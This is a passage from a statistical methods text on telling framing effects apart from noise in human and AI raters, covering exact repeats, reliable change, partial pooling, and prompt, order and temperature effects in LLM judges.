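Opposite changes cancel in the net shift, so a study can pass this test even if many raters' answers depend on the frame. The researcher therefore also needs an upper limit on q. If no rater's answers depend on the frame and w is 18%, about 260 raters who answer twice in each frame should be enough to show that q is below 5%.

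A finding of equivalence can apply to only one measure. Broukhim and colleagues compared listeners who heard the earlier conversation in a single voice with listeners who read it. The rating gap at which people declared one answer the winner was statistically equivalent in the two groups. But those who heard the conversation barely agreed with one another on the ratings, because some of them hardly distinguished between the answers.

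### Checking the plan by simulation

The formulas assume complete data, independent errors and enough raters and items for averages to follow a bell curve. Simulation shows whether the planned analysis still works when these assumptions fail. For the yes-or-no example, a program gives simulated raters the same mix of true opinions as the running example. It then reverses each answer with a 10% probability, removes the expected dropouts and runs McNemar's test. The share of significant results over thousands of repetitions estimates the study's power.

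A model of graded ratings needs random effects for raters and items as well as a noise term. *Simulate data with crossed random factors* is a tutorial with code for an experiment in which people classify faces. The code generates data from known values, fits a model and checks that the model recovers those values. A framing study can replace the faces with its own items and use the variance components from its own pilot.

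The researcher should run the simulation again with no frame effect. About 5% of results should then be significant, and this check can expose a faulty analysis. For example, with nine items and very many raters, the correct cutoff for the average shift is 2.31 standard errors, because nine items give only a rough estimate of how much the effect varies. A cutoff of 1.96 would produce false alarms almost 9% of the time.

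With 1,000 simulated studies, an estimate of 80% power has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The pilot's noise estimate usually adds much more uncertainty, so the researcher should also run the simulation with noise values near the top of that estimate's interval. If power is too low, the researcher can add raters if V(rater)/N is the largest term in the variance formula, or items if V(item)/K is the largest.

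## Deciding whether one rater is responding to the frame

A study can show that a frame shifts approval without identifying which raters it shifted. In the running example, the 500 raters provide clear evidence of a net shift, but more than half of the 138 who switch do so by mistake.

A group percentage also doesn't show how an effect is spread among people. If 15% of answers follow the frame, every rater might follow it 15% of the time, or 15% of raters might always follow it. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, faced this problem with circular preferences, in which someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Data from an earlier experiment with 100 people suggested that about 29% of preference patterns were circular. To test individuals, Birnbaum had 22 people answer each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence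 of circular preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence of changing their true preferences during the study, so even a correct conclusion about one person may not stay true for long.

### The chance that a switcher depends on the frame

Suppose a rater approves of an item under one frame and rejects it under the other. Bayes' rule gives the chance that this rater's true opinion depends on the frame. In the running example, with its 10% error rate, 15% of raters are frame-dependent. They give different answers 82% of the time, compared with 18% for stable raters. The chance is therefore

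0.15 × 0.82 / (0.15 × 0.82 + 0.85 × 0.18) = 0.123 / 0.276 = 45%

The direction of the switch matters too, because 12% of raters truly approve only under A and 3% only under B. A rater who approves under A and rejects under B has a 56% chance of truly responding to the frame, compared with 25% for a rater who does the reverse.

Repeats make the evidence much stronger. Four kinds of rater could approve twice under A and reject twice under B:

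| True opinion | Calculation | Share of all raters |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only under A | 0.12 × 0.9⁴ | 7.87% |
| Approve under both | 0.60 × 0.9² × 0.1² | 0.49% |
| Approve under neither | 0.25 × 0.1² × 0.9² | 0.20% |
| Approve only under B | 0.03 × 0.1⁴ | Almost 0% |

The total is 8.56%, so the chance that the rater is responding to the frame is 7.87 / 8.56, or 92%. If the rater instead approves twice under A but only once under B, the chance is 17%, barely above the 15% for any rater before we see their answers.

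These results depend on the error rate and on how common frame dependence is. The next table varies both, keeping four A-favoring raters for every B-favoring one.

| Error rate | Share of raters who are frame-dependent | Chance after one switch in either direction | Chance after two approvals under A and two rejections under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 45% | 92% |
| 5% | 15% | 63% | 98% |
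| 20% | 15% | 27% | 69% |
| 10% | 5% | 19% | 77% |
| 10% | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 40% |

With 500 raters, the estimated share of frame-dependent raters might range from 11% to 19%. Across that range, the chance that this rater is frame-dependent is 36% to 52% after one switch and 89% to 94% after four consistent answers. A bigger danger is that this rater makes more errors than average. If their error rate is 20%, the chance after four consistent answers falls from 92% to 69%, so it helps to check how often they contradict themselves on exact repeats of other items.

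The calculation applies to one rater's opinion of one item. To judge a rater across items, an analyst can count the items on which all four answers follow the frame. With a 10% error rate, noise alone produces this pattern, in one direction or the other, on 1.6% of items. If errors are independent, only about 0.7% of stable raters would show it on three or more of 24 items.

### The reliable change index

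For graded ratings, the usual test of an individual comes from research on psychotherapy. In 1984, Neil Jacobson and colleagues wanted to know whether a patient's score had changed by more than measurement error could explain. Blampied, in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, sets out the formula that became standard:

reliable change index = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

SEM is the standard error of measurement, and multiplying it by √2 gives the standard error of the difference between two ratings. In the slider example, the SEM is 12 points, so the index is 1.96 × 1.414 × 12, or about 33 points at the 5% significance level. A rater who gives an item 80 in frame A and 50 in frame B has not shown a reliable difference, because the gap is only 30 points.

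Averaging R ratings in each frame divides the threshold by √R:

| Ratings per frame | Gap needed to exceed noise | Chance of detecting a true 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 points | 22% |
| 2 | 24 points | 38% |
| 4 | 17 points | 65% |
| 8 | 12 points | 92% |
| 16 | 8 points | Over 99% |

The last column supports McAleavey's (2021) criticism, in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, that the index is highly insensitive to real changes. Researchers who use the index call a change below the threshold "indeterminate", and that term is right here too. With one rating per frame, most raters with a true 20-point gap would be indeterminate.

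Averaging over items also lowers the threshold. If a rater judges 20 items twice in each frame, an average gap of about 5 points is enough to exceed noise. The analyst can then say that the rater responds to the frame on average across those items, but cannot say which items are affected.

The noise estimate should come from exact repeats. Blampied reports that many researchers instead use the agreement between different questions in a single sitting, because it requires only one test. That doesn't measure how much a person's answers vary between occasions, and McAleavey argues that only retests over short intervals are suitable. *Improving the Reliability of the Reliable Change Index* adds that the threshold also has sampling error. If 50 exact repeats give a noise SD of 12 points, the true threshold for a single pair of ratings could plausibly be from 28 to 41 points.

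A common threshold is also unfair to raters who are noisier than average. In the earlier example, steady raters had a noise SD of 4 points and erratic raters had one of 16.5. With one rating per frame, a 33-point threshold would flag an erratic rater on 15% of items through noise alone, but it would flag a steady rater with a true 20-point gap only 1% of the time.

### Pulling extreme estimates toward the average

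Even a gap that passes the test probably overstates the rater's true response. The raters with the largest gaps tend to be those whose noise happened to push in the same direction as the real effect. A hierarchical model corrects for this by estimating all the raters together and pulling each one toward the group average, which is called partial pooling. In the simplest case,

estimate = group average + B × (rater's gap − group average)

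B = variance of true gaps / (variance of true gaps + variance of noise)

For one item in the slider example, the true gaps have a variance across raters of 25 + 40 = 65. With one rating per frame, the noise variance is 288, so B is 65 / 353, or 0.18. If the item's average gap is 3 points, a rater with a 33-point gap has an estimated true gap of about 8.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to 23, so the frame might not have moved this rater.

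The same figures show why analysts shouldn't rank raters by their raw gaps. Noise accounts for 82% of the variance in those gaps, so only about 28% of the raters in the top tenth by raw gap would also be in the top tenth by true gap.

More data reduces the pull. For a rater's average gap over 20 items, with two ratings per frame, the true variance is 25 and the remaining variance is (40 + 144) / 20, or 9.2. B rises to 0.73, so a rater with an average gap of 15 points gets an estimate of about 12.

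In *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, Rouder and Haaf (2021) use this kind of model to test whether an effect goes in the same direction for everyone. Their main example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word and are usually slower when the word names a different color. The average delay is around 50 milliseconds, but with 100 trials per condition, noise gives each person's measured delay a standard error of about 28 milliseconds. A few people will therefore seem faster when the color and word conflict. This happened to four of 264 people in one dataset, but the hierarchical estimates suggested that everyone's true delay was positive.

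Schramm found a similar benefit for yes-or-no choices when fitting the true-and-error model to individuals. In simulations where each person answered three questions twice in each of 12 or 24 blocks, a hierarchical model often halved the squared error of the estimates compared with analyzing each person separately. Without pooling, even with 24 blocks (144 answers) per person, the conventional chi-square test detected circular preferences in only 44–50% of the simulated people who had them.

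Partial pooling can underestimate strong sensitivity when few raters have it. If 95% of raters ignore the frame and 5% respond to it heavily, a model that assumes sensitivity follows a bell curve will pull the estimates for those 5% too far toward the average. A model with two groups of raters would suit such data better.

For most purposes, the spread of sensitivity across raters is more useful than a list of which raters respond to the frame. Vuorre, Kay and Bolger (2026), in *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity*, describe an effect by its mean and variance across people. In the slider example, the middle 95% of raters have average gaps between −7 and 13 points. Vuorre and colleagues warn that a range calculated this way is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in the mean and variance. If the variance were 44, the upper end of its interval, the range would be −10 to 16 points.

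### Testing whether sensitivity is a stable trait

If some people are generally more sensitive to framing than others, those who respond strongly on one set of items should also respond strongly on another. To test this, the analyst divides the items at random into two halves, calculates each rater's average gap in each half, and correlates the two across raters. In the slider example, with ten items in each half and two ratings per frame, the expected correlation is

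25 / (25 + 184/10) = 0.58

The formula for the reliability of an average then gives 0.73 for all 20 items together, the same as B. With 50 raters, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.58 is about 0.35 to 0.74.

Sensitivity can be a trait even if the correlation between halves is low. With just one item in each half and one rating per frame, the same raters would produce a correlation of only 0.07. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, found the same problem in 24 tasks that measure how well people resist distraction. The noise in single trials was about eight times as large as the true variation between people. In a simulated example with typical amounts of data, a true correlation of 0.78 between two tasks appeared as 0.33. Only more trials per person will remove this bias, not more participants. The classic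 correction for noise didn't solve the problem either, because when the true correlation was 0.80, corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation can't exceed 1.

The gaps need to keep their signs, for example by always subtracting the negative-frame rating from the positive-frame one, because absolute values can make noise look like a stable trait. Suppose that no rater responds to the frame, but half have a noise SD of 4 points and half 16.5. With one rating per frame, the absolute gaps average 4.5 points for the steady raters and 18.6 for the erratic ones. If the items were split into two halves of ten, raters' average absolute gaps in the two halves would correlate at about 0.83.

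The Resistance to Framing scale, a common test of individual sensitivity, calls for caution because it averages absolute differences over 14 problems, and random noise also increases those differences. *Psychometric Properties of the Resistance to Framing Scale* reports reliabilities of about 0.70 and 0.72 for the scale's two parts among 217 people in Indonesia, while other student samples have given figures closer to 0.5 for the whole scale. Even the higher figures could partly reflect stable differences in carelessness. If a frame raises approval of some items and lowers approval of others, signed differences will cancel, so the analyst should instead subtract each rater's average squared difference on exact repeats from their average squared difference between frames.

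### Removing raters who look sensitive

Developers who drop inconsistent raters to clean up their data can lose many who are not frame-dependent. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), one interviewee called retesting "low-hanging fruit" for checking an annotator's quality. In the running example, a rule that removes everyone who switches once would drop 138 of 500 raters, about 77 of them wrongly. Removing only those whose four answers all follow the frame would drop about 56, seven of them wrongly, and would miss 26 of the 75 frame-dependent raters.

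False flags also accumulate over items. A stable rater with a 10% error rate has a 99% chance of switching at least once in 24 frame pairs. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows how many raters such a rule can remove. In one experiment, 60 annotators estimated the chance that people would prefer one AI-generated image to another, and separately the chance of the opposite preference. The two should add up to 100%, and the researchers excluded anyone whose total exceeded 110% on any of four comparisons. The 29 annotators who remained had stronger preferences, so the measured effects grew.

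Excluding raters who switch answers can also change the mix of opinions. Suppose that 60% of raters truly approve of an item and make errors 5% of the time, while the other 40% truly reject it but are less sure, and make errors 20% of the time. The frame affects nobody. Observed approval is 65%, and dropping everyone who switches raises it to 68%, further from the true 60%, because the rule removes more rejecters than approvers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) also warns that removing annotators who disagree with the majority silences minority views. A later section describes how filtering has changed majority verdicts in real ratings of harm.

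Screening raters by background is unlikely to be fairer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral measures explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were.

Removing raters who switch answers between frames makes a dataset look more robust than it is. The cross-frame switch rate drops to zero by construction, but new raters will be just as sensitive to the wording as the original pool was. It is usually better to keep everyone and average each rater's answers over both frames. A developer who must exclude people should set the rule in advance, apply it to separate screening items, and report the results with and without the excluded raters.

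## When the rater is an AI model

Each request to an AI model (a call) starts afresh, so the model can judge the same item hundreds of times without fatigue or memory of its earlier answers. Repeats are cheap and don't need filler items or gaps of several days between them. But an AI model's noise comes largely from a setting that the operator controls, and turning the noise off does not make the model less sensitive to wording.

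### Temperature and repeatability

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and software then draws one at random. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If a is the log-odds of "approve" over "reject" at a temperature of 1, then

P(approve) = σ(a / T)

where σ is the function that turns reward scores into preferences. Lower temperatures push the probability toward 0 or 1, and at zero the software always takes the likelier word. This formula assumes that the model gives its verdict immediately. If it reasons first, random choices in the reasoning add noise too.

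Suppose that a is 0.85 when an item appears in frame A and −0.85 when it appears in frame B.

| Temperature | Approval under A | Approval under B | Self-disagreement rate | Cross-frame switch rate | Excess switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 42% | 58% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | 3% | 97% | 94% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of zero, a model that leans toward approval under one frame and rejection under the other gives the same verdict every time within each frame, but reverses it when the frame changes. This example follows one in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which also points out that lowering the temperature can instead hide the effect of framing. If a model approves 70% of the time under one frame and 55% under the other, it always approves under both at a temperature of zero, and the difference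 disappears. Researchers can't predict which will happen without testing both frames.

A perfect retest score therefore gives no information about framing sensitivity. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, an AI judge gave each of 20 answers the same score twice, for a retest coefficient of 1.000. The model in the table would get the same coefficient at a temperature of zero.

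The paper's alternative is a person-by-phrasing design. (The name comes from exams, where the objects of measurement are people. Here they are the answers that the judge scores.) The judge scores each of 210 answers under three paraphrases of its instructions, while the answers and the scoring checklist stay the same. The analyst then divides the variance among the answers, the phrasings and a remainder, and calculates how dependable a score from a single phrasing is:

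Φ = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(phrasing) + V(remainder)]

The paper tested this design only on simulated data, where its estimates were accurate on average but unreliable in single studies. For a simulated judge with no random noise, Φ averaged 0.865 but ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the middle 90% of studies.

The simulation also assumed that a phrasing raises or lowers every answer's score equally. Messing found that wording mainly affects particular items. In this design, such effects end up in the remainder, which also includes any random noise if there are no exact repeats.

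Other reliability coefficients can depend more on the items than on the judge. In the same paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of the points wrong. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

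### How repeatable AI judges are

AI judges can be very inconsistent at ordinary temperatures. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts at a temperature of 0.6. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For yes-or-no verdicts, 1 minus alpha is essentially the index of inconsistency.

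| Judge | Is a summary factually consistent with its source? | Which of two chatbots did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All of these values fall below the conventional target of 0.80. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the chatbot comparisons. On the other 39%, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so its self-disagreement rate was at least 26%. Repeatability also depended on the question. When the models rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly consistent about coherence and factual consistency, but all three models were erratic about fluency.

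Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried turning random sampling off. Accuracy on the factual-consistency task was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an average single run, a difference within the usual spread between runs. A majority vote over the three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used many more repeats. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, repeating every comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1. The questions covered ten areas, including coding, ethics and writing. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's most common verdict on that question. Each model was fully consistent on at least eight questions, but on eight others more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one. At a rate of 20%,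 two calls on the same question would disagree 32% of the time.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between these calls, so they were not exact repeats. A judge that always picked the first answer would appear to choose at random in this test, even with no random noise. This makes the results at a temperature of zero harder to interpret. There, the average rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, with one question at 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining inconsistency to small variations in how OpenAI's servers process requests, but a preference for the first answer could produce the same pattern. When Feng and colleagues kept the order fixed and ran Qwen3.6 on their own hardware at a temperature of zero, identical calls disagreed only 0.6% of the time.

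The two models seemed to favor first answers to different degrees. Yagubyan reports that the first answer won most calls on 21 of 29 questions for GPT-4o-mini and on 17 for GPT-4.1-mini, though the GPT-4.1-mini result could easily be chance. However, the answers labeled A all came from GPT-4o-mini, so a preference for its own writing may have contributed to that model's higher count.

Yagubyan also compared two versions of the judging instructions on ten questions, with 20 calls per version. The majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be noise, because two sets of 20 calls with the same instructions can produce different majorities on a close question. The second version also asked the judge to work step by step, so the two versions differed in more than wording.

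#### Voting makes verdicts repeatable, not frame-independent

Yagubyan recommends taking a majority vote over repeated calls. A single call matched the 50-call majority 87% of the time, and a vote of 11 calls matched it 95% of the time. The less stable half of the questions needed 15 calls to reach 90%.

But voting has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. In the earlier example, the model approves 70% of the time under frame A and 30% under frame B. A majority of 11 calls would approve 92% of the time under A and 8% under B, so excess switching would rise from 16% to 71%. If a deployed system decides by vote, an analyst should therefore treat each complete vote as one answer and compare votes between frames.

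Repeatability doesn't show that a judge is right, either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small local models score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B on 92%. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed with one another almost perfectly.

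### Separating wording, order and noise

Feng and colleagues provide the most complete method for AI judges that choose between two answers. They collected more than a million verdicts from six models. For each item, they pair every rewording of the judge's instructions with both orders of the answers, then make several separate calls for each combination, or cell. They convert each verdict from a position, such as "the first one", to the answer it favored, so that verdicts can be compared across orders. A verdict can also be a tie or an invalid output.

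The method divides disagreement into four components:

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How much verdicts differ between rewordings, averaged over both orders |
| Order | How much verdicts depend on which answer comes first, averaged over rewordings |
| Interaction | How much the effect of order changes from one rewording to another |
| Call | How often two identical calls disagree |

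The call component is the self-disagreement rate. All four components add up to the chance that two calls disagree when each uses a randomly chosen rewording and order. The prompt component is closely related to excess switching. If the order is random in every call and there are K rewordings, the prompt component is (K − 1)/K times the difference between how often calls with different rewordings disagree and how often calls with the same rewording disagree.

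#### Why the uncorrected score is too high

The obvious way to measure prompt sensitivity is to calculate how often each answer wins under each rewording and see how much these frequencies vary. With only a few calls per cell, the frequencies would vary even if the rewordings were identical. Feng and colleagues show that the uncorrected score is too high, on average, by

(K − 1)U / (2KR)

where K is the number of rewordings, R is the number of calls in each cell, U is the call component, and the 2 stands for the two orders. The formula follows in three steps:

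1. Random noise gives the frequencies in one cell a variance of U/R.
2. Averaging over the two orders halves this to U/(2R).
3. The score measures each rewording's distance from the average of all K rewordings. That average contains some of the same noise, which reduces the excess by a factor of (K − 1)/K.

With six rewordings, two calls per cell and a self-disagreement rate of 20%, the excess is 5 × 0.2 / 24, or about 4 percentage points. Making more calls per cell reduces the excess, but adding more rewordings doesn't.

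The uncorrected score squares observed frequencies, which in effect counts every call as agreeing with itself and makes verdicts within a rewording look too consistent. The correction removes this bias by comparing each call only with other calls, so it requires at least two calls per cell. When every cell has the same number of calls, it gives the same result as the noise correction for graded ratings.

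To check the correction, Feng and colleagues ran a control in which the "rewordings" were byte-for-byte identical, so the true prompt effect was zero. With two calls per cell, Qwen's score was 4.1 points before correction and −0.5 after. They also compared estimates from a few calls per cell with a separate set of 16 calls per cell. With two calls, the correction reduced the average error per item from 3.7 points to 1.6.

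#### A ranking that reversed

The bias can make a noisy judge look more sensitive to wording than a steady one. Feng and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with Google's Gemma-3 on 50 items, using six rewordings and four calls for each combination of item and wording.

| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected prompt effect | 2.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Corrected prompt effect | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |

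Qwen looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma-3 until the scores were corrected for noise, after which Gemma-3 looked more than three times as sensitive as Qwen. The correction formula implies that identical calls disagreed about 19% of the time for Qwen and 1.5% for Gemma-3, so noise had inflated Qwen's score much more.

The reversal is well supported for these 50 items, where the 95% interval for the corrected difference runs from 0.4 to 2.1 points. The interval just includes zero when it also accounts for the choice of items, so the ranking might not hold for other items.

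### What happened when the temperature fell

In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6 and the newer Gemma 4 at three temperatures. Each model judged 40 items under 48 rewordings and both orders, with four calls per cell. The table shows Qwen's results in percentage points.

| Temperature | Prompt | Order | Interaction | Call | Total | Uncorrected prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
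| 1 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 35.4 | 43.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 14.7 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 29.9 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 5.4 | 17.8 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 29.0 | 5.5 |

When the temperature fell from 1 to 0, disagreement between identical calls almost vanished and the corrected prompt effect rose nearly fivefold. The uncorrected score was the same at both temperatures because the fall in noise exactly offset the rise in real sensitivity. At a temperature of 1, with K = 48, R = 4 and U = 35.4 points, the formula gives an excess of 47 × 35.4 / 384, or 4.3 points, which was most of the score. At 0, the excess was less than 0.1 points.

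The evidence for this rise is strong. The 95% interval for the increase is 3.3-fold to 8.5-fold, accounting only for randomness in the calls. Repeating the experiment gave a 5.5-fold increase. The prompt effect also rose on 320 new items and with 24 new rewordings. The increase was smaller for Gemma 4, from 1.9 to 3.3 points.

Twelve of the 48 versions contained exactly the same five sentences in different orders. Among those 12, Qwen's prompt effect rose from 0.7 to 4.6 points, so differences in vocabulary or grammar can't explain the result. This matters because Feng and colleagues had not yet had people check whether the rewordings changed the meaning of the instructions.

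Lowering the temperature still reduced the total number of changed verdicts. Two calls with different rewordings agreed 57% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 71% at zero. Agreement rose because random disagreement fell by more than systematic disagreement rose, so someone who checks only the agreement rate would wrongly conclude that the judge had become less sensitive to wording. The remaining disagreement is harder to remove, because repeating the call no longer averages any of it out.

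#### The order of the answers

At a temperature of zero, the order of the answers affected Qwen more than three times as much as the wording did. Feng and colleagues tested how this affects a common safeguard, in which the judge sees both orders and the answer with more votes wins. They took four votes per decision, using two rewordings in both orders. The share of decisions that tied 2–2 rose from 19% at a temperature of 1 to 39% at zero. Across five sets of calls at zero, all four votes went to whichever answer was shown first in 905 of 929 such ties.

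Balancing the order therefore turns a preference for the first answer into ties instead of false winners. When ties counted as no decision, cooling reduced Qwen's wrong decisions by 13 percentage points without clearly changing its correct ones. When a coin toss settled the ties, estimated accuracy rose by 8 points, although the interval included zero. An analyst comparing approval between frames should keep ties as a separate outcome, since a frame that increases order sensitivity will produce more ties.

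Attempts to reduce one kind of disagreement can increase another. When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen prompts with worked examples instead of paraphrased instructions, its prompt effect fell from 0.3 points to almost nothing, but its order effect rose from 10 to 17. Letting Gemma 4 reason before answering raised disagreement between identical calls from 1.3% to 9.3%.

### When an earlier score appears in the prompt

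An AI judge has no memory of its own, but software often puts earlier verdicts into the prompt, for example when a judge reviews a revised draft. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this changes the score. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide.
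- The prompt also said that the text was a revision.
- The prompt said that the text was a revision, numbered the attempt and gave a prior score.

The prior score was a random number below 4, the threshold for accepting a text, so it carried no information about quality. The researchers made 100 calls for every combination of model, text, condition and temperature, 192,000 in all. Extra calls can't make up for having only 20 texts, so the researchers computed confidence intervals by resampling the texts, not the calls.

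Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores in the third condition than in the first. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for the largest Llama model. The share of texts scoring at least 4 fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. The average drop was nearly the same at temperature 0 (0.27 points) as at 2, the highest setting (0.26), so random sampling can't explain the shift.

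This may not count as framing, because the models had no way of knowing that the score was random, and a reasonable judge might give some weight to what looks like a colleague's opinion. If GPT-4.1 was doing that, a prior score of 3.9 should have lowered its rating of a text less than a prior score of 1.0. The size of the prior score made almost no difference on a creative-writing text, but higher prior scores led to higher ratings on a summary. The third condition also added an attempt number, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the score itself.

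A better-controlled version of the experiment would tell the judge in both frames that any prior score is random, and would include a matched condition with an irrelevant number. Even without those controls, the experiment shows that a test of ordinary noise must keep earlier verdicts out of the prompt, because adding them means the repeat is no longer exact.

Telling the judge to ignore the extra information had mixed results. The score GPT-4.1 gave one summary fell by 0.43 points without a warning and by 0.46 with one. Asking it to analyze each criterion first increased the drop to 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 classify 219 marketing messages by whether they broke the rules. Showing it a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With a warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. A developer who adds such a warning should therefore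 test it on the intended task.

### A protocol for AI raters

The following steps adapt the recommended layout to AI models:

1. Record exactly what the judge is. Feng and colleagues count the model version, the full instructions, the sampling settings, the software that runs the model and the rule that extracts a verdict as parts of the judge. A dated version name is better than a general one, which a provider may later point to a different model.
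2. Use the deployed temperature. A test of Qwen at a temperature of 1 would have missed most of the prompt effect that users get at zero, and a test at zero would have missed most of the noise that they get at 1.
3. Write several rewordings, at least ten or so if the question is about wording in general, and have people check that they mean the same thing.
4. Show candidate answers in both orders under every rewording, and keep the order fixed for exact repeats. If the judge rates one item at a time, balance the order of the answer options instead. Reversing the answer letters had large effects in Lin's depression study.
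5. Make at least two independent calls in every cell. Each should start a new conversation with its own random seed, and the software should not return a stored answer from an earlier call.
6. Mix the conditions together in time. If all the calls for frame A run on Monday and all those for frame B on Friday, a change to the provider's system could look like a framing effect.
7. Keep ties and invalid outputs as separate outcomes. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs were invalid, so the few usable verdicts might not have been typical.

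The protocol takes 2,000 calls for 50 items, with ten rewordings, both orders and two calls per cell. The correction for noise is essential with so few calls per cell.

Extra calls per cell are more valuable here than in a study of the average shift. Feng and colleagues prove that the smallest prompt effect a study can reliably detect is proportional to

1 / (R√(NK))

where N is the number of items. Doubling the calls per cell halves this limit, while doubling the items or rewordings lowers it by only 29%. For the same total number of calls, a study with a quarter of the items and four times the calls per cell can detect an effect half as large. But that result applies only to the items and rewordings in the study, not to other content.

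Two calls per cell are enough to correct the average over many cells, but they give little information about any one item. For an item that matters on its own, such as a policy that an AI judge will approve or reject, the analyst can afford 20 or more calls in each frame. If the judge approves in 14 of 20 calls under one frame and 6 of 20 under the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. If the analyst picked the item because of its large gap, they should confirm the gap with a fresh set of calls.

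## Judging whether an observed shift is framing dependence

A shift that is too large to be chance may still not be framing dependence. Raters may have become stricter between one question and the next, or they may have noticed a real difference in meaning. An analyst can rule out these explanations by asking five questions in order:

1. Does switching between frames exceed the exact-repeat baseline?
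2. Does it exceed the switching that a placebo rewording causes?
3. Does the shift recur in the same direction on repetition?
4. Does it survive counterbalancing?
5. Are the frames equivalent?

### How to answer the five questions

To answer the first question, the analyst compares the switch rate between frames with the rate predicted from exact repeats of both frames. A net shift in approval is also enough for a "yes" if unequal errors can't explain it. The net shift matters when a frame slightly changes many raters' chances of approving. If a frame lowers everyone's chance from 60% to 50%, the switch rate exceeds the predicted rate by only 1 percentage point, but the net shift is 10 points.

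Comparing frame pairs with placebo rewordings shows whether the frame itself matters. Suppose answers change on 18% of exact repeats, 26% of placebo rewordings and 27% of frame pairs. Nearly all of the increase from exact repeats to frame pairs then comes from changing the text at all, or from raters who recognize the exact repeats and copy their earlier answers.

The recommended layout lets the analyst compare the frames twice, first A with first B and then second A with second B. In the running example, 138 of the 500 raters switch in the first comparison. In the second, about 56 of those 138 switch in the same direction, eight switch in the opposite direction and 74 don't switch. If noise were the only cause, and equally common in both frames, raters who switched twice would be as likely to reverse direction as to repeat it. This check works even when switches in opposite directions cancel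 out in the net shift. Repeating the study with new raters shows whether the net shift holds for other people.

Counterbalancing separates the effect of the frame from the effect of order. Suppose that raters who see A first rate A 12 points higher than B, while raters who see B first rate A 4 points lower than B. The frame effect is the average of 12 and −4, or 4 points. The other 8 points of the 12-point difference come from raters becoming stricter between the first rating and the second. A study that always showed A first would have reported a frame effect of 12 points.

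Equivalence of the framings is the last test because it can't be determined from the ratings, but judges should check it before the study begins. A shift caused by a real difference in substance, or by information conveyed by the choice of words, would pass the first four tests.

| Answers | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 is no, and the intervals exclude any effect large enough to matter | Framing dependence is negligible for these raters and items |
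| 1 is no, but the intervals are wide | Undetermined |
| The study has no exact repeats | A net shift may be real, but individual sensitivity is undetermined |
| 1 is yes, 2 is no | Raters react to any change of text, or remember exact repeats |
| 1 and 2 are yes, 3 is no | Undetermined: the shift may be chance or specific to one occasion |
| 1 to 3 are yes, 4 is no | The order explains the shift |
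| 1 to 4 are yes, 5 is no | Raters respond to a difference in substance or information |
| 1 to 4 are yes, 5 is in doubt | Raters respond to the wording, but framing dependence is undetermined |
| All are yes | Framing dependence |

If a study has no placebo or always uses the same order, the answer to that question is unknown, and so is the verdict.

### Selecting raters by their first answer

Suppose a company asks 1,000 people whether they approve of a policy, then shows a new wording to those who said no. About 26% of them now approve. About as many would have approved if the company had repeated the old wording, so the shift is not evidence that the new wording is persuasive.

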